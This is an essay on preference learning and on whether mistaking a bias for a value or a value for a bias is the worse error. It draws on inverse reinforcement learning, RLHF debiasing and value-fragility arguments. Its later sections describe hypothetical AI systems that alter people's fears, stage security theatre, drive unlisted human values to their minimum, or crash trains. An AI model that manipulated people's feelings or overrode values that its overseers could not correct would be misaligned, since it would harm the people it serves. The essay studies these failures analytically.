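# Mistaking a human bias for a value, or a value for a bias: which error costs more?

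## Biases, values and the two ways of confusing them

People who want to serve others often learn what those others want by watching what they choose. Economists infer consumers' tastes from their purchases, and AI developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This works well when people choose what serves them, but they sometimes misjudge odds, put things off or accept whatever default they are given. Anyone who learns from choices therefore has to decide which patterns are mistakes to correct and which reflect what people care about and should be respected. They can mistake a bias for a value or a value for a bias, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which error does more harm.

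Suppose a woman, Marta, makes an 800 km trip several times a year and always drives. The drive takes most of a day and the flight about an hour, and driving is more dangerous per kilometre. An assistant, human or software, books her travel and knows only that she has turned down every flight so far. Her fear may come from believing that planes crash far more often than they do, in which case she would fly if she knew the odds, and the assistant should show her the figures and suggest the plane. Or she may know the odds and still prefer the long drive to an hour of terror. Then the assistant should book the car and not try to persuade her to fly.

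There is evidence that avoiding flying can reflect a bias and evidence that it can reflect a value. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, analysed US transport data for the three months after the attacks of September 2001 and estimated that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than had died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. That looks like a mistake on a large scale, although the toll does not show that every one of those drivers erred, because a person who knew the odds could accept a slightly higher chance of dying to escape hours of fear. In surveys, people say they would pay more than twice as much for a given cut in risk when travelling by air as when taking a taxi, and an important reason is that many people suffer more while flying and would pay to suffer less.

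### Choice, preference and value

A choice is what a person does when she has more than one option. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices by assuming she makes no mistakes. Marta drives when she could fly, so on this assumption she ranks the car above the plane. In ordinary usage, a preference is a person's own mental comparison of the value of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop the mental part and define preference by choice alone. Economists have largely not gone that far. If they had, nobody could describe Marta as choosing against her preferences, and the question of whether her choice reflects a bias or a value would not arise.

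A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake, so that serving it makes her life go better by her own standards. A bias is a systematic way in which her choices fail to serve what she cares about. An observer therefore needs some view of what the person values to call a pattern in her choices a bias.

Most behaviour reflects both values and biases. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. The child's choice reveals a taste that ice cream parlours should cater to. The worker's choice probably reveals several things, including confusion about risk, since surveyed workers, on average, rate their employer's stock as safer than a diversified fund.

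A true preference is the ranking a person would have once her mistakes were gone. The best-known definition comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He defines it as the ranking she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Some dispute that people have such a ranking. Harsanyi thought that without the idea of a true preference, we could make sense of the claim that someone wants what is bad for her only by judging her by somebody else's standard.

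The definition does not settle Marta's case, because her dread may rest on a false belief and still hurt. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi let the person's own informed preferences, his later name for true preferences, determine how much weight such displeasures get. He presumed that people would give them less weight than displeasures with a sound basis, but still some. Marta may therefore have some claim to be spared the flight even if she has the odds wrong.

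### The four cases

Her fear is a bias or a value, and the assistant treats it as one or the other.

| | Assistant treats the fear as a value | Assistant treats the fear as a bias |
|---|---|---|
| **The fear is a bias** | Bias-as-value error: she keeps driving, and loses time and safety for nothing she cares about | Correct: she learns the odds and flies |
| **The fear is a value** | Correct: she drives and escapes the dread | Value-as-bias error: she flies, and suffers what she had chosen to avoid |

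The bias-as-value error is catering to a person's mistake as if it reflected something she cares about. The value-as-bias error is correcting or ignoring something she does care about as if it were a mistake.

Both are live risks in AI. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who study how machines might learn human preferences, warn in *The dangers in algorithms* (2022) that a system trained on behaviour may classify human irrationalities as values and then optimise for them. Attempts to avoid this expose people to the opposite error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They assume that people hold true preferences which bias can obscure. A second language model estimates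 the probability D that a given judgement reflects a bias, and the researchers then set a parameter β, which governs how much the judgement counts, to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the threshold at which discounting sets in, and k is its steepness. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and a suspect judgement with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. At the start of training, the suspect judgement therefore has about a twentieth as much influence on the model as the other.

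The method made the trained models choose biased answers less often on test sets that mark one answer to each question as unbiased. Marta's refusals have no answer marked this way. If the judging model classified her dread as a bias, the same formula would leave her with almost no influence.

### What sets a bias apart from its neighbours

Random noise scatters choices on both sides of what a person wants, while a bias pushes them one way. Armstrong, in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, imagines someone who values a keyboard at $25 and whose stated price varies around that figure with a standard deviation of $5. If an experimenter first makes her think about the last two digits of her social security number, her price moves a quarter of the way towards them. If the digits are 90, she offers ¾ × $25 + ¼ × $90, or about $41. Averaging a hundred such offers reduces the random variation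 to about 50 cents but leaves the $16 gap unchanged.

Many AI researchers nevertheless model people's mistakes as random noise. The usual formula makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out this formula and criticises it. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. If β is positive, the formula assigns the higher utility to whichever of two options a person picks more often. A researcher who fits it to Marta's trips will therefore conclude that she likes driving better than flying, whatever her reason for not flying.

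A false belief can be a single wrong fact. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. If he were told the truth, he would ask for A. A bias repeatedly produces errors of one kind, and it can persist after any one of them is corrected. Employees' faith in their own company's shares seems to be such a bias. Beshears and colleagues report that when Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out much of their workers' retirement savings, workers at other American firms hardly reduced their holdings of employer stock.

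Changing one's mind is not in itself a mistake. Marta may plan to fly, then think again and decide that driving suits her better. A predictable reversal is more suspicious, and Beshears and colleagues give a model of it. Suppose, using their numbers, that flying causes Marta 4 units of dread on the day and brings her 6 units of benefit the day after, and that she gives everything later than today half its weight. Weeks ahead, the flight is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so she plans to take it. On the morning itself it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she drives, though she has learned nothing new. Her choices now reveal two contradictory rankings. An observer can't tell from her behaviour alone which one is the mistake, and must add a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake.

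Weakness of will is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the philosopher Donald Davidson's definition, on which a person is weak-willed when she does something intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to her and judging that, all things considered, it would be better. Marta is weak-willed if she pulls out of the drive thinking that she ought to be at the airport. *What in the world is weakness of will?* distinguishes this from revising one's resolutions too readily, which can happen without any conflict at the moment of action because the person's judgement has changed too. A single lapse of either sort is not a bias. If Marta lapses before every trip, though, her choices systematically fail to serve what she cares about, and the pattern meets the definition of a bias even though she has no facts wrong. Harsanyi treats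 drug addiction similarly. If an addict has decided after careful reflection that he wants to stop, and shows he is serious by, for instance, seeking medical help, then stopping is his real preference, however often he gives in.

Finally, a preference can be immoral without being mistaken. Harsanyi allowed that sadism, envy, resentment and malice may persist despite full information and careful thought, and so count as true preferences under his definition. He still excluded them from his measure of social good, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. If Marta drove because she enjoyed frightening other motorists, the assistant would have good reason to refuse her the car, without any reason to think she had misjudged what she wanted.

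### One word for several kinds of thing

Even when "bias" is separated from related terms, it can refer to several kinds of thing. AI researchers often model a person's behaviour with a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for the person, and a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. In this model, a bias is any way the planner differs from a perfectly rational one. People use the word more broadly in everyday speech, and Marta's fear could be any of several kinds of bias.

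If her reluctance to fly is a bias, it could be a flaw in prediction, where she remembers crashes from the news and so expects too many of them. It could lie in how she weighs her desires, if the wish to avoid an unpleasant hour tomorrow overrides a stronger, longer-term wish to see more of her family. It could arise when she chooses an action, if she predicts and weighs well enough but then takes whichever option the booking page lists first. Or it could be a desire she does not endorse, such as an aversion to planes that she would like to lose.

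These call for different remedies, with different risks. Correcting a prediction does not change what Marta cares about, and if the correction was unnecessary, she has only lost a few minutes reading statistics. Reweighting her desires changes how much each of them counts. Removing an unendorsed desire goes further, because such a desire is the same kind of thing as a value, and only her attitude to it makes it a bias. An assistant that misreads that attitude removes something she cares about. Even a desire she endorses can be mistaken for a bias, because people endorse desires that conflict. Marta may want never to board a plane and also want to be the sort of person who goes anywhere, and anyone who forces the two into one consistent ranking will treat part of what she endorses as an error.

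### Three prices for a box of chocolates

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong describes a set of cases that show how gradual the boundary between biases and values is. Each starts from a price that someone will pay for chocolates and changes one detail. In the first, the buyer considers the last two digits of her social security number, and her offer moves towards that number. Psychologists call this anchoring, and almost everyone agrees that it is a bias. In the next, one vendor is normally polite and the other very rude, and Armstrong expects buyers to offer the rude one less. He expects people to disagree about whether this is a bias. The rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but people have reasons not to reward it. In the last case, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and hardly anyone would call the difference in price a bias.

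Only the number case rests on experiments; the other two are predictions, though fairly safe ones. In all three, an observer sees a detail change and the price change with it. The cases differ in whether people recognise the detail as a reason to pay more or less, and the prices don't show this. Similarly, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for one model of bias that biased and unbiased people can act identically. Armstrong sees hope in the fact that people mostly agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share a model of one another that a machine might learn.

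People agree most about what is a bias and what is a value in cases where nobody needed help deciding. Real markets also have less clear cases. Beshears and colleagues note that people buy Coke although they prefer Pepsi in blind tastings, and allow that this may be no problem if drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good. They are more critical of investors who choose an expensive fund over a cheap one that tracks the same share index, partly because of its marketing, since index funds are a commodity and their fees differ by a factor of about ten. The brand influences both choices, but it plausibly adds something to the drink and very little to the fund. Marta's fear falls between these two cases. The dread is part of what a flight is like for her, as the bottle is part of the drink, but it may also come from a wrong idea of what she would be buying.

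### What "safer" means

If the assistant cannot tell a bias from a value, it has to choose which error to risk. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong (2019) says he fears losing a valid preference more than treating a bias as one. But he also lists the fear of flying among the few biases that do a lot of harm. His general leaning therefore does not settle Marta's case, which depends largely on what would make one error safer to risk than the other.

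It could mean a smaller average loss. Let p be the probability that her fear is a bias, B the loss from deferring to it if it is a bias, and V the loss from overriding it if it is a value. The average loss is then p × B if the assistant defers to the fear and (1 − p) × V if it overrides it. Suppose p is 0.7, B is 2 for the lost day and the added danger on the road, and V is 4 for the terror. Deferring then gives an average loss of 1.4 and overriding gives 1.2, so booking the flight is slightly better on average.

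It could instead mean a smaller worst-case loss, which doesn't depend on p. On the same numbers, serving the fear can lose at most 2 and overriding it can lose 4, so the car is now the safer booking. This result depends on how finely one divides the cases. B already includes a small chance of death on the road, averaged in with many uneventful drives. If a fatal accident is treated as a separate case, the car loses its advantage, though a plane crash must then be treated as a separate case too.

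It could also mean wronging her less, regardless of the losses. Harsanyi held that asking a competent adult to live by other people's preferences instead of her own is a morally unacceptable imposition. He thought coercing people for their own good was justifiable only to prevent utterly intolerable damage, but he saw nothing wrong with withholding help, such as refusing to buy an alcoholic another drink without forcibly stopping him from drinking. By that standard, the assistant may argue with Marta and perhaps even decline to arrange the drive. But booking the flight without asking her would wrong her, even if her fear was a mistake and the flight went well, which would be a success under both ways of counting losses.

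## Why choices alone cannot tell a bias from a value

Marta has turned down every flight so far, but her assistant cannot tell from this whether she has the odds wrong or won't accept an hour of terror for a shorter journey. Observing more of her choices would not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour fits many different combinations of values and mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the sensible one.

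Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, p, applied to a reward function, R. Her policy, π, is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. So that the argument doesn't depend on small samples, they assume the observer knows π perfectly. Watching her further would then teach the observer nothing, and the only task left is to infer p and R from π.

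### Three accounts of the same trips

Suppose Marta only ever faces two situations. If the road is open, she can drive or fly, and she drives. If snow has closed it, she can stay at home or fly, and she stays at home. Each of these accounts fits her behaviour perfectly:

| Her planner | Reward for driving or staying at home | Reward for flying | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Never flying |
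| Always takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Always flying |
| Ignores rewards and follows π regardless | 0 | 0 | Anything |

A planner that ignores rewards would produce the same trips whatever rewards it was given. So for any reward function, some planner turns it into π. This proves that behaviour alone places no limit on what a person might want.

An assistant that knows only Marta's choices can serve her badly however it acts. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have got her and the one it did get her. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem which implies that, for any way of acting, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the regret from a single booking is at most 2, and an assistant that always books the car risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin between car and plane lowers the worst expected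 regret to 1, and no other rule does better.

Plausible explanations fit Marta's choice to drive just as well as the implausible one that she longs to fly and always does the opposite. Suppose the time saved by flying makes it worth 3 to her, while driving is worth 1. If her dread of flying lowers its value to her by 4, flying is worth −1 and she is right to drive. If she instead exaggerates the danger enough to lower her estimate by 4, flying is still worth 3 to her, but she judges it to be worth −1 and drives by mistake.

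The same choice can fit two opposite goals, both of them plausible. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a full house at poker and must call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Calling is sensible in both cases, although she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

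### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, which computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for Marta's policy is a million bits long. No compatible pair can have a much shorter program, because adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The odd pairs in the table need programs only slightly longer than the policy's, because each consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "do this whatever the reward" or "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". They are therefore among the simplest possible accounts of her. Reversing the sign of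 both planner and reward also takes only a few bits, so every sensible account of Marta has an almost equally simple counterpart in which she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

Changing how simplicity is measured doesn't help. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the account on which she wants nothing, and penalising it only in the planner favours the one on which she never errs. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out both accounts, but still allows ones that treat her as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in others. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible account was very short to write, but they would already need to know which account was sensible.

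Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the odd ones. It would have to record how far each choice departs from what serves the person, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on who was judging. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which answers to a famous puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A "reasonable" division of Marta's behaviour into values and mistakes may therefore contain information about the judge that is not in her behaviour. This part of the case is less secure, but the sign reversal does not depend on it, because even if the sensible account were as simple as any other, its opposite would be too.

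### What more data can and cannot do

Armstrong's keyboard buyer, whose offers drift towards any number she has just heard, shows the same difficulty in an ordinary experiment. Consider three theories of her:

- **Noise:** the keyboard is worth $25 to her, and her offers vary at random.
- **Bias:** the keyboard is worth $25 to her, her offers vary at random, and the number distorts them.
- **Taste:** her offers vary at random, but the number changes what the purchase is worth to her, to ¾ × $25 + ¼ × the number.

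If the number is 50, her offers will average $31.25, whereas the noise theory predicts an average of $25. Because her offers have a standard deviation of $5, each one multiplies the odds against the noise theory by about 2.2 on average, and after twenty offers those odds have typically grown by a factor of about six million. The bias theory and the taste theory, however, agree on the probability of every possible offer, so even a million offers would leave the odds between them unchanged. They are also about equally complicated, because both contain the same formula, one in the planner and the other in the reward function. An observer could break the tie by always preferring simple tastes, but this rule would dismiss many of people's complicated tastes in food and music as biases.

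The taste theory requires only that the buyer enjoy naming a price close to a number she has just heard, odd as that sounds. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, adds a second effect of this kind. An announcer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and a bidder offers more for the milk. She may prefer milk chocolate, or she may prefer dark and be swayed by the words. Suppose her favourite is worth $10 to her and the other $8, and that the words add $2 to her bid for milk and take $2 off her bid for dark. A lover of dark chocolate then bids $10 for milk and $8 for dark, the same bids a lover of milk chocolate would make if the words had no effect. The words may bias her or change how much she enjoys the chocolate, and so may any number the announcer mentions. Armstrong counts six combinations that produce identical bids.

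An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by letting the bidder choose which number the announcer reads out. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should ask for a low one, so that she can match it for less money. Someone who knows that numbers distort her bids should ask for the amount she would have bid anyway. But this test works only if people want to keep their money and either understand anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Armstrong accepts that these assumptions are true of people. He argues that an AI system can't learn them from observation alone, and that without them, another taste, for asking for certain numbers, would also explain the result.

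### The same circle in economics

The economist Bernheim describes the problem as circular. In most studies, researchers treat a choice as a mistake if it goes against the person's true preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistaken, so they can't do either step first.

He illustrates the difficulty with two economists who agree completely about how people choose. Both think every option has two scores, s and u, and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u passes a threshold. One economist thinks s measures how noticeable an option is and u measures how good it is, so people choose the most noticeable of the acceptable options. The other thinks the reverse, so people choose the best of the options they notice.

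Suppose the threshold is 5 and there are three savings funds:

| Fund | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

People choose B, because A misses the threshold and C has a lower s. They should have had C if u measures quality and A if s does, so both economists would call the choice a mistake but correct it in opposite directions. In Bernheim's story, their daughter disagrees with both because she thinks the scores are two sets of real preferences that people struggle to reconcile. Asking people how happy they are might help, but Bernheim expects their answers to rise with both scores, since attractive options also tend to draw attention. He instead proposes looking for evidence that people misunderstood their options, which requires more than the choices themselves.

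### Assuming which biases people have

Researchers can avoid the theorem's result by ruling out most planners in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for two kinds of failing besides random error. People may hold false beliefs, and they may give too much weight to rewards that come soon. In the paper's model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person.

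Suppose k is 1 and a walker is five steps from a vegetarian café that is worth 10 to her. The route there passes a donut shop that is three steps away and worth 6. At the start, the café counts for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donuts for 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for the full 6 and the café, still two steps away, for 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a record of someone's walks, the program calculates the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error.

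In one test, the walker chose the donut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. A program that did not allow for impatience inferred that she preferred donuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who judged the same walks agreed. This is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her next walk.

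When people wrote their own explanations without that background, they appealed to false beliefs and ordinary preferences more than to temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. The match suggests that the model contains some of the assumptions people make about one another, but it does not test those assumptions. The researchers also left out of the program the possibility of a walker who always does the worst for herself. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

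### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from behavior instead of specifying them in advance. They simulated agents moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and some also made random errors. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to work out which squares the agents valued.

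They had to assume that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. This still allowed the reversed account, in which the agent minimises the opposite rewards, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, they assumed that the agents were close to rational, and built this in by first training the network on simulated agents that planned perfectly.

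Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the possible reward in the version with known rewards and 86.4% in the version that started by assuming the agents were rational. Both did better than when the researchers fixed a single model of the agents in advance. But the network planned imprecisely, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When the agent was rational, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network that was given most of the rewards.

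When the planner and rewards were learned together from scratch, without either assumption, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, earning 2.6% of what was possible. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the agents would do. On new grids it predicted 72% of the rational agent's moves, against 64% for the version that started from rationality. The exact planner predicted only 26% and still recovered nearly all the reward, partly because several moves are often equally good. A developer who chose between these systems by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned least about what the agents wanted.

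These were simulated agents on simple grids, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had written it. Knowing the rewards in seven-eighths of cases is also a demanding requirement. In Marta's case, we would need to know what she wants in most of her life before trying to interpret her fear of flying.

### Unlimited data and other kinds of evidence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the problem would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and asks how to derive from it any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open. A more accurate model of her behaviour imitates her better, but an assistant meant to outperform her must know which parts of her behaviour to discard. It therefore needs a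 model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". He allows that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

Imitating Marta does not avoid the choice between the two errors. An assistant that copies her perfectly will book the car every time, and if her fear is a bias, the assistant has mistaken a bias for a value.

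Christiano also suspects that cognitive scientists may one day conclude that the question was badly posed. Readers of an online essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, raised a similar objection. The essay describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the machine presses another. The switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it always wanted, or change what it wants. One reader replied that the machine wants nothing, any more than a retractable pen does. That seems right about the machine, but Marta does have values, and her refusals still fit more than one account of them.

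Evidence about how people reach their decisions could help where behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann write two programs for Alice the poker player, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's manner. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants the money, provided that the variable labelled "cards" stands for the cards. The signals in a human brain have no labels, so an observer would first have to decide what each one meant.

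Bias is only part of the difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and AI researchers infer rewards from sequences of choices. These researchers usually assume that people choose rationally, but even then, many reward functions fit the same choices. Suppose a traveller drives nine times in ten and otherwise flies. An observer can reproduce her behaviour exactly by setting each option's reward to the natural logarithm of how often she chooses it, which gives −0.11 for driving and −2.30 for flying. But if she drives because she needs a car when she arrives, these rewards assign the value to driving itself, and the observer would wrongly predict that she would keep driving if her destination got good buses.

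If a chooser is rational, experiments can solve much of this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching her in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no number of environments is enough if she may be biased. Researchers can instead assume the values and look for the errors. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, which let them infer what players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Few decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

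### Choosing an assumption

The assistant therefore needs a normative assumption to interpret Marta's choices. It might treat her refusals as values unless it finds that she has the odds wrong, or as a bias unless she confirms them after seeing the figures. Both rules use some evidence beyond her choices. The first better protects her from having a value mistaken for a bias, and the second from the reverse error.

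The better rule depends on the losses from those errors. B is again the loss from deferring to a bias, V is the loss from overriding a value, and p is the probability that her fear is a bias. Deferring has the lower average loss when p is below V / (B + V). If B is 2 and V is 4, the assistant should defer unless it is more than two-thirds sure that her fear is a bias. That threshold rises to 90% if V is 18 and B is still 2, and it is 50% if the two losses are equal.

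If the bias account and the value account predict the same trips, watching her drive for another year will not change p, which still depends on the assistant's assumptions. The assistant cannot learn B and V from her choices either, since both are losses by her own standards. It has to estimate them from what it knows about people in general, including how much they suffer from keeping a mistake and from losing something they care about.

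## The argument that losing a value is worse than keeping a bias

Armstrong offers a general reason to expect that overriding a value costs more than deferring to a bias, though he has something larger in mind than Marta's travel bookings. He imagines an AI system that puts together a full account of what a person wants and then acts on it with great power. Many philosophers would simplify that account by removing its oddities. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong argues for leaving them in, biases included. The argument has four premises:

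1. Human value is fragile. Leaving out one part of it can ruin an outcome that contains all the others.
2. A bias kept as a value is only one item among many, and the system weighs it against everything else the person wants.
3. Biases are less coherent than ordinary preferences, so they constrain a system very little. It can satisfy them cheaply by finding a way round them.
4. This gets cheaper still as the system grows more capable, because it has more strategies to choose from.

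He concludes that a system in doubt should treat a pattern in someone's choices as a value.

The fragility premise implies that the loss from overriding a value (V) is large, and the other three premises imply that the loss from deferring to a bias (B) is small. The larger V is relative to B, the more confident the system must be that something is a bias before overriding it.

### Bread, terrorism and a sleeper train

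Armstrong supports the claim that satisfying a bias does little damage by comparing a bias to a simple price control. If a government caps the price of bread and does nothing else, loaves get smaller and bakeries make more cake to replace the more expensive breads. Bakers and customers lose a little, because they would have chosen a different mix of bread and cake, but they lose much less than if they had carried on as before under the cap. To control prices effectively, the government would have to keep responding, by regulating the size of loaves, then their quality, then cake, which would do far more damage. Armstrong thinks a bias resembles the single rule, because it doesn't adapt when a system finds another route to the same end.

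He sees something similar in health care. Most people hate the idea of trading some lives against others, yet health systems do it constantly. Professional rules keep individual doctors from facing such choices, and large organisations make them bureaucratically, so no one person bears the pain of deciding.

His main example is terrorism, which he thinks people are obsessed with at a large cost. He imagines an AI system that aims to keep as many people alive as possible while respecting their fear of terrorism. It would put on the most efficient and spectacular security theatre it could, using visible measures to make people feel safer. It would prioritize preventing terrorism deaths over other deaths only as much as it had to. It might also calm people's gut reaction to attacks, which would remove much of the attacks' effect.

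Marta's assistant could do the same on a small scale by booking a sleeper train. Marta would avoid the plane, lose little of her day and travel more safely than by road. Suppose this cuts the loss from deferring to a mistaken fear from 2 to 0.5, while the loss from overriding a real value stays at 4. The assistant should then defer unless it is more than 89% sure that the fear is a bias, compared with 67% when the car was the only alternative.

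The train fully accommodates Marta's fear, but the terrorism case is less clear-cut. A system that calms people's reaction to attacks changes their fear, just as it would if it had classified the fear as a bias. Security theatre satisfies people only if what they want is to feel safe. If they want protection from terrorists in particular, it gives them only the appearance of protection, even if the same system saves more of their lives in other ways.

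### Whether one missing value ruins everything

The idea that value is fragile comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. A second mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what the feelings refer to, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

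Boredom is a good example for Armstrong's argument because it could easily be mistaken for a bias. Someone who has found the best restaurant in town but eats somewhere else on Friday gets a worse dinner by her own ranking. Yudkowsky notes that most systems built to maximise a goal would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. An observer who expected people to behave that way would count her choice on Friday as a mistake.

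"Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, but more than one possible omission would. Armstrong's argument therefore also needs to show that leaving out a doubtful pattern might be one of those ruinous omissions. That is plausible for a liking for variety, but much less so for a dislike of aeroplanes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still reduce a missing attribute to get more of something in its goal, so it would not have settled.

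In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the machine's goal, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The designers benefit at first, but the gains level off and then reverse, until they are worse off than when they started. The same happens whichever two of the four they choose.

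Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the lowest possible level of something need not be a disaster. Their proof of unlimited loss requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. It also requires that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. Marta's peace of mind can fall only so far on an hour-long flight, so an assistant that ignores her dread can do her only limited harm.

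Ruin also depends on the machine pursuing a fixed goal without interruption. In the same model, people gain if the machine leaves the missing attributes unchanged, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of them. People can also gain by revising the machine's goal at regular intervals, if it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts the fragility argument partly because its examples involve a person who writes down a list of human values and forgets one entirely, much as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A system that learned faces from examples would get some details slightly wrong, but its faces would usually have nostrils. She also thinks the argument assumes that an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of goals permanently. If people can go on correcting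 such systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence, an empirical question on which she has seen little analysis.

Her point about faces is a good reply to the fear of forgetting a value, but a weaker reply to the fear of mistaking one for a bias. A system may learn from examples that people tire of repetition, yet still classify this as an error and leave boredom out.

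The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks fragility depends on how hard a system pursues its goals. The usual example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Its goals are so unlike ours that even a weak effort produces little that people care about. A system that tries to be helpful and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean might behave much as we would wish until it pursued those ideas to an extreme. Some goals also need few resources, and a system that cares even a little about what others want may give them much of it. Carlsmith still takes the worry seriously, but he thinks neither the examples nor the abstract arguments establish when it applies.

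These doubts narrow Armstrong's premise to the claim that dropping a value can be ruinous when a powerful system pursues the remaining values to the limit and nobody can step in. He did have powerful systems in mind, but the narrower premise doesn't cover an assistant that books a few trips a year for a customer who can complain.

### Whether a bias stays one item among many

If the fragility of value is a reason to fear leaving out a value, it may also be a reason to fear adding a false one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a collision. The system gives the first three the same ratings but rates the collision 1. It values every setting that people like, but it crashes the trains because it also values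 the collision, and values it most.

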